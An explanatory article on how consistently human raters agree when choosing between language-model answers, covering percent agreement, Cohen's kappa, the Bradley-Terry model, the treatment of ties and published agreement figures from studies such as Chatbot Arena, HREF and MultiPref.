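# How reliable human preference ratings of language model answers are: agreement with others and with oneself

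## What a preference rating is and how agreement is calculated

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions that have no answer key, so developers ask people which answers are better. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two answers from language models, then picks the better answer or calls a tie. The prompt and its two answers make up one comparison, and the rater's judgment is a preference rating. Raters may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users. Developers use these ratings to train and rank models, so it matters whether a second rater would make the same choice and whether the first rater would make it again.

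### The rating task

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. Four raters judged each comparison. Each rater either called a tie or chose an answer and marked it as slightly or significantly better. In the example, the prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is a 356-word response with a numbered list of factors to consider. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the taste of the person who will wear the necklace. The raters disagreed, and a rater could reasonably prefer the long answer for its help in deciding or the short one for its brevity.

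Other projects collect preferences differently. Raters for HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the answers directly. Zhang and colleagues then subtract one score from the other, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, common in some early work, that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers often discard the extra detail. Even where raters used all eight points, developers reduced each rating to A or B before training on it, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

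On public websites, users write the prompts themselves. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best known of these sites, where two anonymous models answer side by side and the user votes for one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Its designers asked for comparisons because they saw no way to get a large, changing crowd to follow one grading scheme. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. Its users can react to single messages as well as vote on the whole conversation, and they learn which models they were talking to only after giving feedback.

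All of these formats record a relative judgment, so the preferred answer may still be wrong. For example, a rater comparing two faulty proofs can reasonably prefer the one with the less serious error.

### What the ratings are used for

Developers use many preference ratings for training. They fit a reward model, which scores answers, to the raters' choices, and then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Public sites also use votes to build leaderboards, which rank models by how often users prefer their answers. Researchers use ratings to test LLM judges, which are language models prompted to choose between answers in place of a person. The usual test is how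 often the judge picks the answer that people picked. Inconsistency in the ratings affects all of these uses. It also limits how accurately any predictor can match the ratings, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models and leaderboards both need a way to turn choices into scores, and most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

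P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the probability that a rater chooses one over the other depends only on the gap between them. With no gap, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1.5 gives the higher-scored answer an 82% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. At a gap of 1.5, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose the higher-scored answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the other.

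A leaderboard gives each model one score, estimated from many votes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite an example with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons between them, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model has to score individual answers, and each answer typically appears in only one comparison. One rating per comparison is enough to train on, but measuring agreement requires having the same comparisons rated again, by other raters or by the same ones.

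The formula also rests on assumptions about why raters disagree, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Every answer has one fixed true score, the same for everyone. Each rater perceives that score with a personal bias added and picks the answer that seems to score higher. The differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. (Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a closely related formula, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.) Under these assumptions, raters disagree because their perceptions scatter around a shared value, and how much they disagree depends only on how close the two answers' true scores are.

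Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the scores are exact and the act of choosing is random. This difference affects how often raters agree with themselves. If answer A wins a comparison 82% of the time, perhaps 82 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 18 firmly prefer B, or perhaps all 100 waver and each would pick A 82% of the time. Choices collected once from each rater can't distinguish these cases. In both, two raters drawn at random match with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%. But if the same person judges the comparison twice, the two choices always match in the first case and match only 70% of the time in the second.

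The formula also cannot represent every pattern of preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two exceptions. First, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Second, raters may belong to groups with different tastes. Identifying those groups requires rankings of three or more answers, not just choices between two.

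### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

Inter-rater agreement is the share of comparisons on which two different raters make the same choice. Test-retest agreement is the share on which one rater makes the same choice again later. Researchers report inter-rater agreement far more readily because it needs only a second rater, while test-retest agreement requires bringing the same people back.

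Agreement with others and agreement with oneself are separate measures. Two people who choose different necklace answers might each make the same choice every week for a year. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which proposes a statistical framework for human labeling, reports that disagreement among its annotators came largely from stable individual tendencies, with certain pairs of people regularly agreeing or regularly disagreeing. Low inter-rater agreement is therefore compatible with perfect self-consistency. Only a repeated rating by the same person can reveal self-contradiction.

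Both figures measure reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well a measurement measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, explains the difference with thermometers. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate, while one whose readings vary at random is unreliable, and its readings are useless.

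Raters can be consistent and still share a bias. If they all favor longer answers whatever the content, they will agree with one another and with their own earlier choices, but length will decide the result. Adding raters with the same bias does not help, because averaging removes only the errors that vary from one rating to the next. Changing the design sometimes does. For example, if raters favor whichever answer appears first, swapping the order makes them contradict themselves. The Stanford chapter makes this point about LLM judges, and the same logic applies to people.

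Validity is also harder to measure. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a statistical paper, uses "validity" only for a rater's agreement with a gold standard, and "reliability" for agreement between raters. A doctor's reading of a scan can sometimes be checked against a later biopsy. Studies of preference ratings mostly report reliability because questions like the necklace one have no gold standard.

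### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the number of matches divided by the number of comparisons. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons, with no ties allowed, and choose as follows.

| | Rater 2 picks the first answer | Rater 2 picks the second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the first answer | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Rater 1 picks the second answer | 14 | 36 | 50 |
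| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They match on 37 + 36 = 73 comparisons, so their agreement is 73%. To judge that figure, we need to know how often they would match by guessing. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates chance agreement with two coins tossed together, which show the same face about half the time.

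Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this into account. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall habits:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, Rater 1 picks the first answer 50% of the time and Rater 2 picks it 51% of the time. By chance, they would both pick the first answer on 0.50 × 0.51 of the comparisons and both pick the second on 0.50 × 0.49, which adds up to 0.50. Their observed agreement is 0.73, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means that the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

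For two-way choices in which the raters pick each side half the time, chance agreement is always one half, and the formula shrinks to

kappa = (A − ½) / ½ = 2A − 1

where A is percent agreement written as a fraction. Agreement of 60% thus gives a kappa of 0.20, 75% gives 0.50, and 90% gives 0.80. The same expression turns up in the literature under other names. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes the S coefficient of 1954, which treats all categories as equally likely and reduces to 2A − 1 when there are two. Kowalska and colleagues describe a "prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa" with exactly that formula. It is a handy conversion for preference ratings, because a study that shuffles which answer appears first will usually get a near-even split.

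Several scales describe kappa values such as 0.46 in words, but their labels do not match. Kowalska and colleagues discuss eye examinations that produced a kappa of 0.18, which is "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on two others. They call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. The precision of the figure is more useful than its label. With 100 comparisons, an observed agreement of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 64% to 82%, and kappa anywhere from 0.29 to 0.63. James recommends reporting such intervals routinely.

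Some designs need other coefficients. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so it penalizes "slightly better" against "much better" less than a choice of opposite winners. Fleiss's kappa extends the calculation to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and any type of scale, even when some raters have skipped some items, as usually happens in large projects. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation measures the share of variation that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Kappa with quadratic weights, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, estimates the same quantity.

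An ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for any of these measures. If one rater scores every answer two points higher than another does, giving 4s and 5s instead of 2s and 3s, their scores correlate perfectly but are never equal. This gap counts as disagreement if the analyst compares raw scores, but not if the analyst compares the difference between each rater's scores for two answers, as with HelpSteer2.

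### High agreement with a kappa near zero

Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their judgments fall into one category. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an AI assistant can tell when a user's stored preference should guide its answer and when the situation makes it irrelevant. Two annotators checked 200 of its test pairs, judging among other things whether each pair was a properly controlled contrast. On that question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0.

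Kappa is correctly zero when one annotator accepts every pair and the other accepts 99.5% of them. The two will agree exactly 99.5% of the time, whatever the pairs contain, so chance agreement equals observed agreement. On another question, the two annotators rejected three and six situations out of 400, never the same ones. Agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. On a third question, they accepted all 400, and kappa was undefined because the formula then divides zero by zero.

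The annotators were not necessarily guessing. As Lu and colleagues point out, agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions, and there were very few exceptions on which to test it. The effect also appears in less lopsided data. In the eye examinations, two specialists judging whether dogs were fit to breed agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), nearly always by saying yes, which gave the kappa of 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that yes and no were about equally common, but kept the number of matches at 53, kappa rose to 0.77. Statisticians have proposed alternatives that are less sensitive to such imbalance, such as Gwet's AC1, but the simplest remedy is to report percent agreement and the split between categories alongside kappa.

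Uneven splits can affect kappa for preference ratings too, because the split depends on how the analyst labels the choices. If the two raters with 73 matches compared a strong model against a weak one every time, their choices could be labeled by position on the screen or by model. Labeled by position, the choices divide evenly and kappa is 0.46. Labeled by model, with one rater choosing the strong model 80 times and the other 81 times, the same choices raise chance agreement to about 0.69 and lower kappa to 0.14. The second kappa excludes the agreement expected from both raters usually preferring the strong model, and measures only whether they chose the weak model in the same comparisons. A kappa for preference ratings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels were used.

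The agreement rate also depends on the unit being counted. The PairPref annotators also marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed 87.7% of the time on individual replies, but agreed on the complete set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations, because differing on any one of the four replies counts as disagreeing on the set.

### What happens to ties

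How ties are treated can change the agreement rate more than any of these refinements. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected public votes on models that handle images as well as text, and asked doctoral students to judge some of the same comparisons as an expert check on those votes. On 100 comparisons that three of the students judged, they agreed with one another 77% of the time when ties were left out and 59% when ties were included.

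A hypothetical set of 100 comparisons shows how the same ratings can yield both numbers. Two raters choose the same winner on 54 comparisons and opposite winners on 16. On 25 more, one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and on the last 5 both call a tie.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third choice | (54 + 5) / 100 | 59% |
| Any comparison with a tie is dropped | 54 / 70 | 77% |
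| A tie against a winner earns half a match | (54 + 5 + 12.5) / 100 | 71.5% |
| No tie option, and undecided raters guess | (54 + 12.5 + 2.5) / 100 | 69% |

Dropping ties removes the comparisons on which at least one rater saw little to choose between the answers, so the 77% measures agreement on an easier set of comparisons. When ties are included, a tie and a preference count as the same disagreement as two opposite preferences, so the 59% can seem too low. Part of the gap is due to chance, because two raters who guess among three options agree only a third of the time, compared with half the time for two options. The S coefficient corrects for this, assuming all options are equally likely. It is 0.54 for the experts without ties and 0.39 with them, so a difference remains after the correction.

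Researchers must make a similar decision about strength of preference. When Zhang and colleagues counted the comparisons on which raters disagreed, they left out those where every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference, even if the raters slightly preferred different answers. A stricter definition of disagreement would have produced a higher count from the same ratings.

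## How often different people prefer the same answer

In most published studies, two people judging the same comparison make the same choice 60% to 80% of the time. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. A few studies report figures as low as 44% or as high as 90%, but they differ in the kinds of answers compared, the raters recruited and the way matches were counted.

### Figures from before 2025

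Researchers still judge agreement between raters against rates from the early years of RLHF. Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, list three of these rates next to their own results: 73.0% for OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries, 63.0% for Anthropic's 2022 data on helpful and harmless answers, and 77.3% for InstructGPT. If raters had to pick one of two answers, as Stureborg and colleagues describe, these correspond to kappas of about 0.46, 0.26 and 0.55. The Anthropic figure measures agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, who had different jobs and training.

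*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier work commonly reported 60% to 75% agreement between people. Before 2025, a developer would have expected roughly that range, although it covers several different tasks.

### User votes checked by experts

To check its users' votes, *Chatbot Arena* had two Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the comparisons. Each comparison paired GPT-4-Turbo with either Llama-2-13B, a much smaller open model, or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and typically spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

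| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Student 1 and Student 2 | User and Student 1 | User and Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.1% |

The students usually agreed with each other more often than with the users, but in the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons, Student 2 agreed with the users more often than with Student 1.

In the image study by Chou and colleagues, users and doctoral students agreed 72% of the time excluding ties and 56% including them. The students agreed with one another only slightly more often, at 77% and 59%. With 100 comparisons, these differences could easily be due to chance.

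*Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users overlooking factual errors, but the gap may not reflect expertise alone. The users had written the prompts and knew what they wanted from an answer, while the experts had to infer it. Only the experts were instructed to check facts.

### Studies from 2024 to 2026

Newer studies cover a wider range of raters and tasks. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 50 candidates and hired 16 crowdworkers for *HREF*, a benchmark for how well models follow instructions. Four of them judged each of 1,752 comparisons, spending about three minutes on each. Stureborg and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare messages that answered a concern about vaccines by appealing to an unrelated opinion the reader held, such as support for the military. The crowdworkers judged which message made better use of that opinion.

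For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data. Jin and colleagues asked three doctoral students, all native Chinese speakers, to judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers.

Two projects used raters with more preparation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, spent $132,400 recruiting and training people to judge how well models handle social situations, such as a tense conversation between former colleagues. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, had two researchers in language processing rank AI-written research proposals on ten topics the researchers knew well. For each topic, the researchers ranked four proposals on five criteria, and Ma and colleagues converted the rankings into 150 comparisons.

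| Study | Raters | Comparisons | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | Two graduate students | 160 | Not stated | 79.4% and 89.8% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Users and the two students | 160 | Not stated | 72.8% to 83.1% |
| Chou and colleagues | Three doctoral students | 100 | Left out / included | 77% / 59% |
| Chou and colleagues | Users and doctoral students | 100 | Left out / included | 72% / 56% |
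| Stureborg and colleagues, first round | Crowdworkers | Three raters each | Third option | 57.3% |
| Stureborg and colleagues, second round | Top 8% of those crowdworkers | Three raters each | Third option | 73.2% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 16 screened crowdworkers | 1,752 | Third option, rarely used | 67.0%, one rater against the other three |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 graduate students | 720 | Third option | 59% |
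| Jin and colleagues | Three doctoral students | 300 | Third option | 76.7% to 80.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained paid raters | 5,702 scenarios | "Both good" and "both poor" | 39.2%, all three raters |
| Ma and colleagues | Two language-processing researchers | 150, from 10 topics | Third option | 44.0% |

A higher figure in this table does not mean the raters were better. The researchers in the bottom row agreed least, though they know more about their subject than the crowdworkers higher up. Comparing any two rows requires considering how the studies differed.

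### How far apart the answers are

Raters usually agree when one answer is clearly better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two raters prefer the same answer 50% of the time when the answers have equal scores. This rises to 61% when the scores differ by 1 and 91% when they differ by 3. A researcher could therefore get any agreement rate in the published range by changing only the pairs of answers.

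In the expert check in *Chatbot Arena*, the students preferred GPT-4-Turbo to its opponents 82% to 89% of the time, so many of the choices were probably easy. The site collects more votes on models of similar strength, because those rankings are harder to settle. Two experts would therefore probably agree less often on a typical vote from the site than they did in the check.

Uneven matches also raise the agreement expected by chance, if the choices are labeled by model. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, one student chose GPT-4-Turbo 82.5% of the time and the other 89.4%. Two people with these habits would match on about 76% of comparisons even if their choices were otherwise unrelated:

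0.825 × 0.894 + 0.175 × 0.106 ≈ 0.76

The observed 79.4% is barely higher than chance agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.16. The students agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was generally better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but hardly agreed on which individual answers were exceptions. For the comparison with Llama-2-13B, the same calculation gives chance agreement of 79% and a kappa of about 0.51. Both kappas are approximate because the calculation treats every judgment as a win for one model.

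The difference between the two kappas is harder to explain. GPT-4-Turbo won about as often against both opponents, so the size of the quality gap cannot explain all of it. Some of it may be chance, since even a figure of 79.4% based on all 160 comparisons has a margin of error of about six points.

Jin and colleagues may also have found high agreement because their pairs were easy to judge. They collected answers from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and always kept GPT-4's answer when selecting answers for a prompt. Six language models that judged the same 300 pairs mostly agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This would be expected if many of the pairs had an obvious winner, but the models may also have agreed because they share the same biases.

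### How many options raters have

Raters agree less often when they have more options. Wang and colleagues had three raters choose among four options for each item: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are poor. All three chose the same option on 39.18% of items, only two did on 52.54%, and each chose a different option on 8.29%.

The 39% looks much worse than the other figures in the table, but it measures something stricter, because a single dissenter is enough to break the agreement. To compare it with the others, we can count pairs of raters. Three raters form three pairs. All three pairs match when everyone agrees, and one pair matches when two agree and one differs. The share of matching pairs is therefore

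39.18% + 52.54% / 3 ≈ 56.7%

which is close to the 59% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found with three options.

In Wang and colleagues' study, all three raters agreed a little under three times as often as they would have by chance. The raters picked A in 39% of votes, B in 44%, and one of the two kinds of tie in the other 17%. Three people guessing in those proportions would all agree nearly 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues use a lower chance rate of 6.25%, which assumes that guessers choose all four options equally often. Compared with that rate, the raters agreed more than six times as often as chance. For pairs of raters, chance agreement based on the actual proportions would be about 36%, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.3.

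Even when everyone has the same options, people differ in how readily they call a tie. This explains most of the low agreement between the two researchers in the study by Ma and colleagues. They made the same judgment on 44% of comparisons and preferred opposite proposals on 10%. On the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. One researcher called ties on 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other called them on at most 17%. On clarity, they agreed on 20% of comparisons and never preferred opposite proposals.

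When both researchers picked a winner, they must have agreed between 73% and 81% of the time, about as often as the doctoral students in the image study when ties were left out. We can give only a range because Ma and colleagues do not report how often both researchers called a tie, though it was at most 17% of the time. The sample is small, with 150 comparisons from only ten topics, and the 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from 30% to 58%.

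The treatment of ties also matters for the data from Dsouza and Kovatchev. Their students made the same choice on 59% of comparisons and picked opposite winners on 19%. On the other 22%, one student had no preference and the other picked a winner. Since "no preference" made up 20% of all ratings, both students must have chosen it on about 9% of comparisons, which leaves 50% on which they picked the same winner. Depending on the rule, their agreement is:

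- 59% if "no preference" counts as a third choice
- about 72% if any comparison with a "no preference" is dropped
- about 66% if undecided students had to guess
- 81% if only opposite winners count as disagreement

The third of these figures is the fairest comparison for the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, which came from the same data. The students' 59% is lower, but they would probably have agreed about as often if they had been required to pick one answer.

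### What the raters are judging

Lyu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how agreement varies with subject matter, because they used the same pool of raters and instructions for 11 kinds of task. Agreement was lowest for open questions (59.5%), followed by brainstorming (62.6%), combining several documents (62.8%), summarizing (63.4%) and writing new text (66.3%). It was higher for classification (69.8%), rewriting (69.9%), fact checking (71.0%), questions about a supplied passage (71.9%) and extracting information (73.8%), and highest for reasoning about numbers (74.3%).

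The researchers' explanation is that answers to open-ended tasks differ in many ways at once, such as content, detail and tone, and people weigh these differently. Raters can check the answer to a question about a sales table. This explanation fits most of the ranking, but open questions are a partial exception. Lyu and colleagues give the example of whether tomatoes contain MSG, which is a factual question. Raters may have had trouble checking facts that the prompt did not supply, or both answers may have been correct and differed only in style.

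The 438 prompts average about 40 per task, so the order of neighboring tasks in this ranking could easily change in a new sample. The 15-point gap between the highest and lowest tasks is still informative.

Agreement depends on the criterion as well as the task. The two researchers who ranked proposals for Ma and colleagues never contradicted each other on clarity, but they preferred opposite proposals in about 17% of their judgments of feasibility. Raters who are asked only which answer is better overall must each decide how much weight to give these qualities.

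### Who the raters are and what they are told

Stureborg and colleagues raised agreement from 57.3% in their first round of rating to 73.2% in their second. For the second round, they invited back only the 8% of crowdworkers who had scored highest on a tutorial. They also increased pay from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, offered $100 bonuses to the best quarter of raters, and sent raters feedback on their work.

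This is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell what caused it because selection, pay and feedback all changed at once. The answers changed too, because the researchers replaced some of the smaller models that had written the first batch with larger ones.

Selecting raters by their tutorial scores also changes what the figure measures. The tutorial taught raters which answer the researchers considered correct and why. People who scored well either already shared the researchers' view or learned it quickly, so it is not surprising that they agreed with one another. The 73.2% is a good estimate of how consistently such people can apply the researchers' standard, but it is little help in estimating how often two members of the public would prefer the same vaccine message.

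Most of the other studies involved some selection of this kind. Lyu and colleagues admitted only candidates who got at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. Wang and colleagues had internal experts review a sample of each rater's work and removed the rater's batch if fewer than 75% of the sampled items passed. They also gave raters detailed rules for settling particular conflicts. For example, a response that misreads a character's emotions loses whatever its other merits, and a compromise is unacceptable if it makes a character look weak and does harm in the long run. Two raters who follow these rules will agree in some cases where their own preferences differ.

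Dsouza and Kovatchev, by contrast, asked students to judge "quality" and left the word undefined to allow for personal interpretations. Their 59% therefore comes closer to measuring what people prefer when nobody tells them what to value, although all the raters were students on the same graduate course.

Expertise has no consistent effect across these studies. Graduate students who checked facts agreed with each other up to 90% of the time, but researchers judging proposals in their own field agreed 44% of the time. Expert knowledge should help raters agree when one answer contains an error they can find. Experts can't look up how good a research proposal is, and they may have firm, differing views about what makes one promising.

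### Choosing between answers or scoring them singly

Many developers ask people to choose between two answers because they believe this is easier than giving scores. Stureborg and colleagues tested the idea in their first round by randomly assigning crowdworkers to one format or the other. Those who chose between two messages agreed 57.3% of the time, compared with 44.2% for those who scored each message from 1 to 5. Members of the research team had already found the scale difficult because they could not settle what separated a "well tailored" message from a "very well tailored" one.

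Part of the gap comes from ties. Raters who compared two messages directly called them equal 8.5% of the time, while single scores produced a tie 19.5% of the time. If raters otherwise split evenly between the two messages, chance agreement would be about 43% for direct choices and 36% for scores. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) would then be roughly 0.26 for direct choices and 0.13 for scores, so raters would still agree more when choosing directly.

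Dsouza and Kovatchev found a much smaller difference. The same students judged the same answers in both formats at different times, so the difference can't come from having different people in each group. They agreed with each other on 59% of comparisons when choosing between answers and on 54% when the researchers worked out their preferences from scores given to single answers. Weighted kappa was almost the same, at 0.40 and 0.38.

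Their results also show that students contradicted each other less often when they scored each answer. They picked opposite winners on 14% of comparisons, against 19% when they chose directly. Scoring still lowered exact agreement, because it produced more cases in which one student had a preference and the other did not (32% against 22%). A developer who mainly wants to avoid contradictory training data might reasonably prefer the scores.

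Raters also disagreed over different answers in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev marked the items on which two students' ratings were furthest apart in each format, and the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the disagreement arose only because some answers are hard to judge, the two sets should have overlapped more.

The two studies suggest that raters agree exactly somewhat more often when they choose directly between answers than when they score them. The gap may be larger in the vaccine study because its criterion was unusual, so raters had little everyday experience to help them decide what a 4 should mean.

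### Comparing one rater with a group

Some studies compare each rater with a group instead of with one other person. This usually gives a higher agreement rate, because a group's most common choice is more stable than one person's. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two random raters match 68% of the time, but one rater matches the majority of three others 74% of the time. Lyu and colleagues compared each rater's choice with the most common choice of the other three raters and reported 67.0% agreement. Leaving aside the few ties, this is equivalent to between 62% and 67% agreement for two individuals, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread across comparisons.

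In Wang and colleagues' main dataset, pairs of raters agreed about 57% of the time. In a smaller test, three experts labeled 152 items and cross-checked one another's labels, and a randomly chosen rater matched the experts' label 84% of the time. The two figures come from different samples, so they are not strictly comparable, but an LLM judge that matched the expert labels 70% of the time would look better than a human when compared with the 57% figure and worse when compared with the 84% figure.

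### Scores and correlations

Studies that collect scores often report a correlation, which is on a different scale from percent agreement. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found far less consistency. Four trained raters scored 60 one-sentence interpretations of what a speaker in an interview had meant, with three raters judging each sentence. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between 0.49 and 0.55.

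A standard result in statistics makes it possible to translate these numbers into choices. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and two raters' scores have correlation r, then the probability that both raters give the higher score to the same one of two randomly drawn answers is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and a correlation of 0.967 gives 92%. The raters in the interview study would therefore agree on roughly two choices in three, which is typical of the studies in the table, even though a reliability of 0.5 sounds low.

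Han and colleagues also report reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three raters' scores, and Tiwari reports 0.996 for the average of nine. Averages are more reliable than individual scores, so these figures are not comparable with agreement between two people.

The 0.967 is still exceptionally high for individuals, most likely because the answers varied widely in quality. All 300 came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the questions included mathematics and factual knowledge. A model that small will often fail completely and occasionally succeed, and nine people can easily agree on which answers succeeded. A correlation rises when the answers vary more in quality, even if each rater's errors stay the same size. The 92% also applies to two answers drawn from the whole set, which may answer different questions. Two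 answers to the same question will often be closer in quality, so raters would agree on them less often.

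## Three explanations of why ratings disagree

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 80 of them choose answer A. Two people drawn at random from that group will agree about 68% of the time, which is typical of published studies. Researchers explain the 20 votes for answer B in three ways. Answer A may be better, and the 20 people who chose B made a mistake. People may want different things, and those 20 really prefer B. Or many of the 100 may have had no preference until someone asked for one, and then chose based on whatever they happened to notice.

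### Error in measuring a shared quality

Even if one answer is better, raters can still disagree because they make mistakes. They misread prompts, overlook false claims, get tired and press the wrong button. These mistakes matter less as votes accumulate. If each rater independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, two raters will agree only 68% of the time, but the majority of nine raters will pick the better answer 98% of the time.

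Standard reward modeling relies on this reasoning. When several people rate the same comparison, developers usually keep only the majority label, the choice most raters made. The Bradley-Terry model likewise treats minority votes as random variation around a shared value.

*Chatbot Arena* applies the same idea to whole models by assuming that each has a "true score". Its designers also tested a way to detect users whose votes differ suspiciously from everyone else's, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times. However, a model can have a true score even if some comparisons have no right answer. The site defines the score as the best fit to the votes of its whole population of users, and calculates margins of error that hold even if the Bradley-Terry formula fits those votes poorly. A leaderboard can therefore accurately reflect users' average preferences while those users disagree about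 many individual answers. The designers attribute most of the disagreement between their two expert raters to prompts that have no correct answer.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that good methods can remove much of the error. They recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study in which researchers check whether clearer instructions would have prevented each disagreement. They also warn against writing rules for everything. In a UCLA project, researchers who wanted high agreement wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

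Kraus and Kroll expect some disagreement to remain. They distinguish tasks by how much the rater has to contribute. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one correct answer, so anyone who disagrees has probably miscounted. Guidelines can define most of what a rater needs to label a photograph, but some photographs will be ambiguous. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll argue that such tasks have no single true label. They class "What is a good meeting summary?" as subjective, and most preference ratings are more like that question than like counting.

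A developer may need a single answer even when raters disagree. Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters that block unsuitable questions from reaching a workplace chatbot. They asked 80 people about 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked, and agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). Averaging about 16 judgments per question still showed that people considered most of the questions matters of opinion or values, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter. The average was useful because it described how the filter's likely users saw the questions, whether or not any question had a correct label.

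### Real differences between people

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake, because they want different things from an answer. A long explanation of Schrödinger's cat may suit a physics student but bore someone who only wants to understand a joke.

Zhang and colleagues read comparisons on which raters disagreed and sorted the causes into ten categories, only one of which consists of errors. Some prompts leave the task unclear. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database), one model described itself as a robust server and another displayed a database command line. Both were reasonable interpretations. Other disagreements concern length, layout, technical level or literary taste. Raters also differ over refusals. When asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model rejected the idea and another offered a list. Zhang and colleagues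 conclude that individual tastes explain most of the disagreement in their data.

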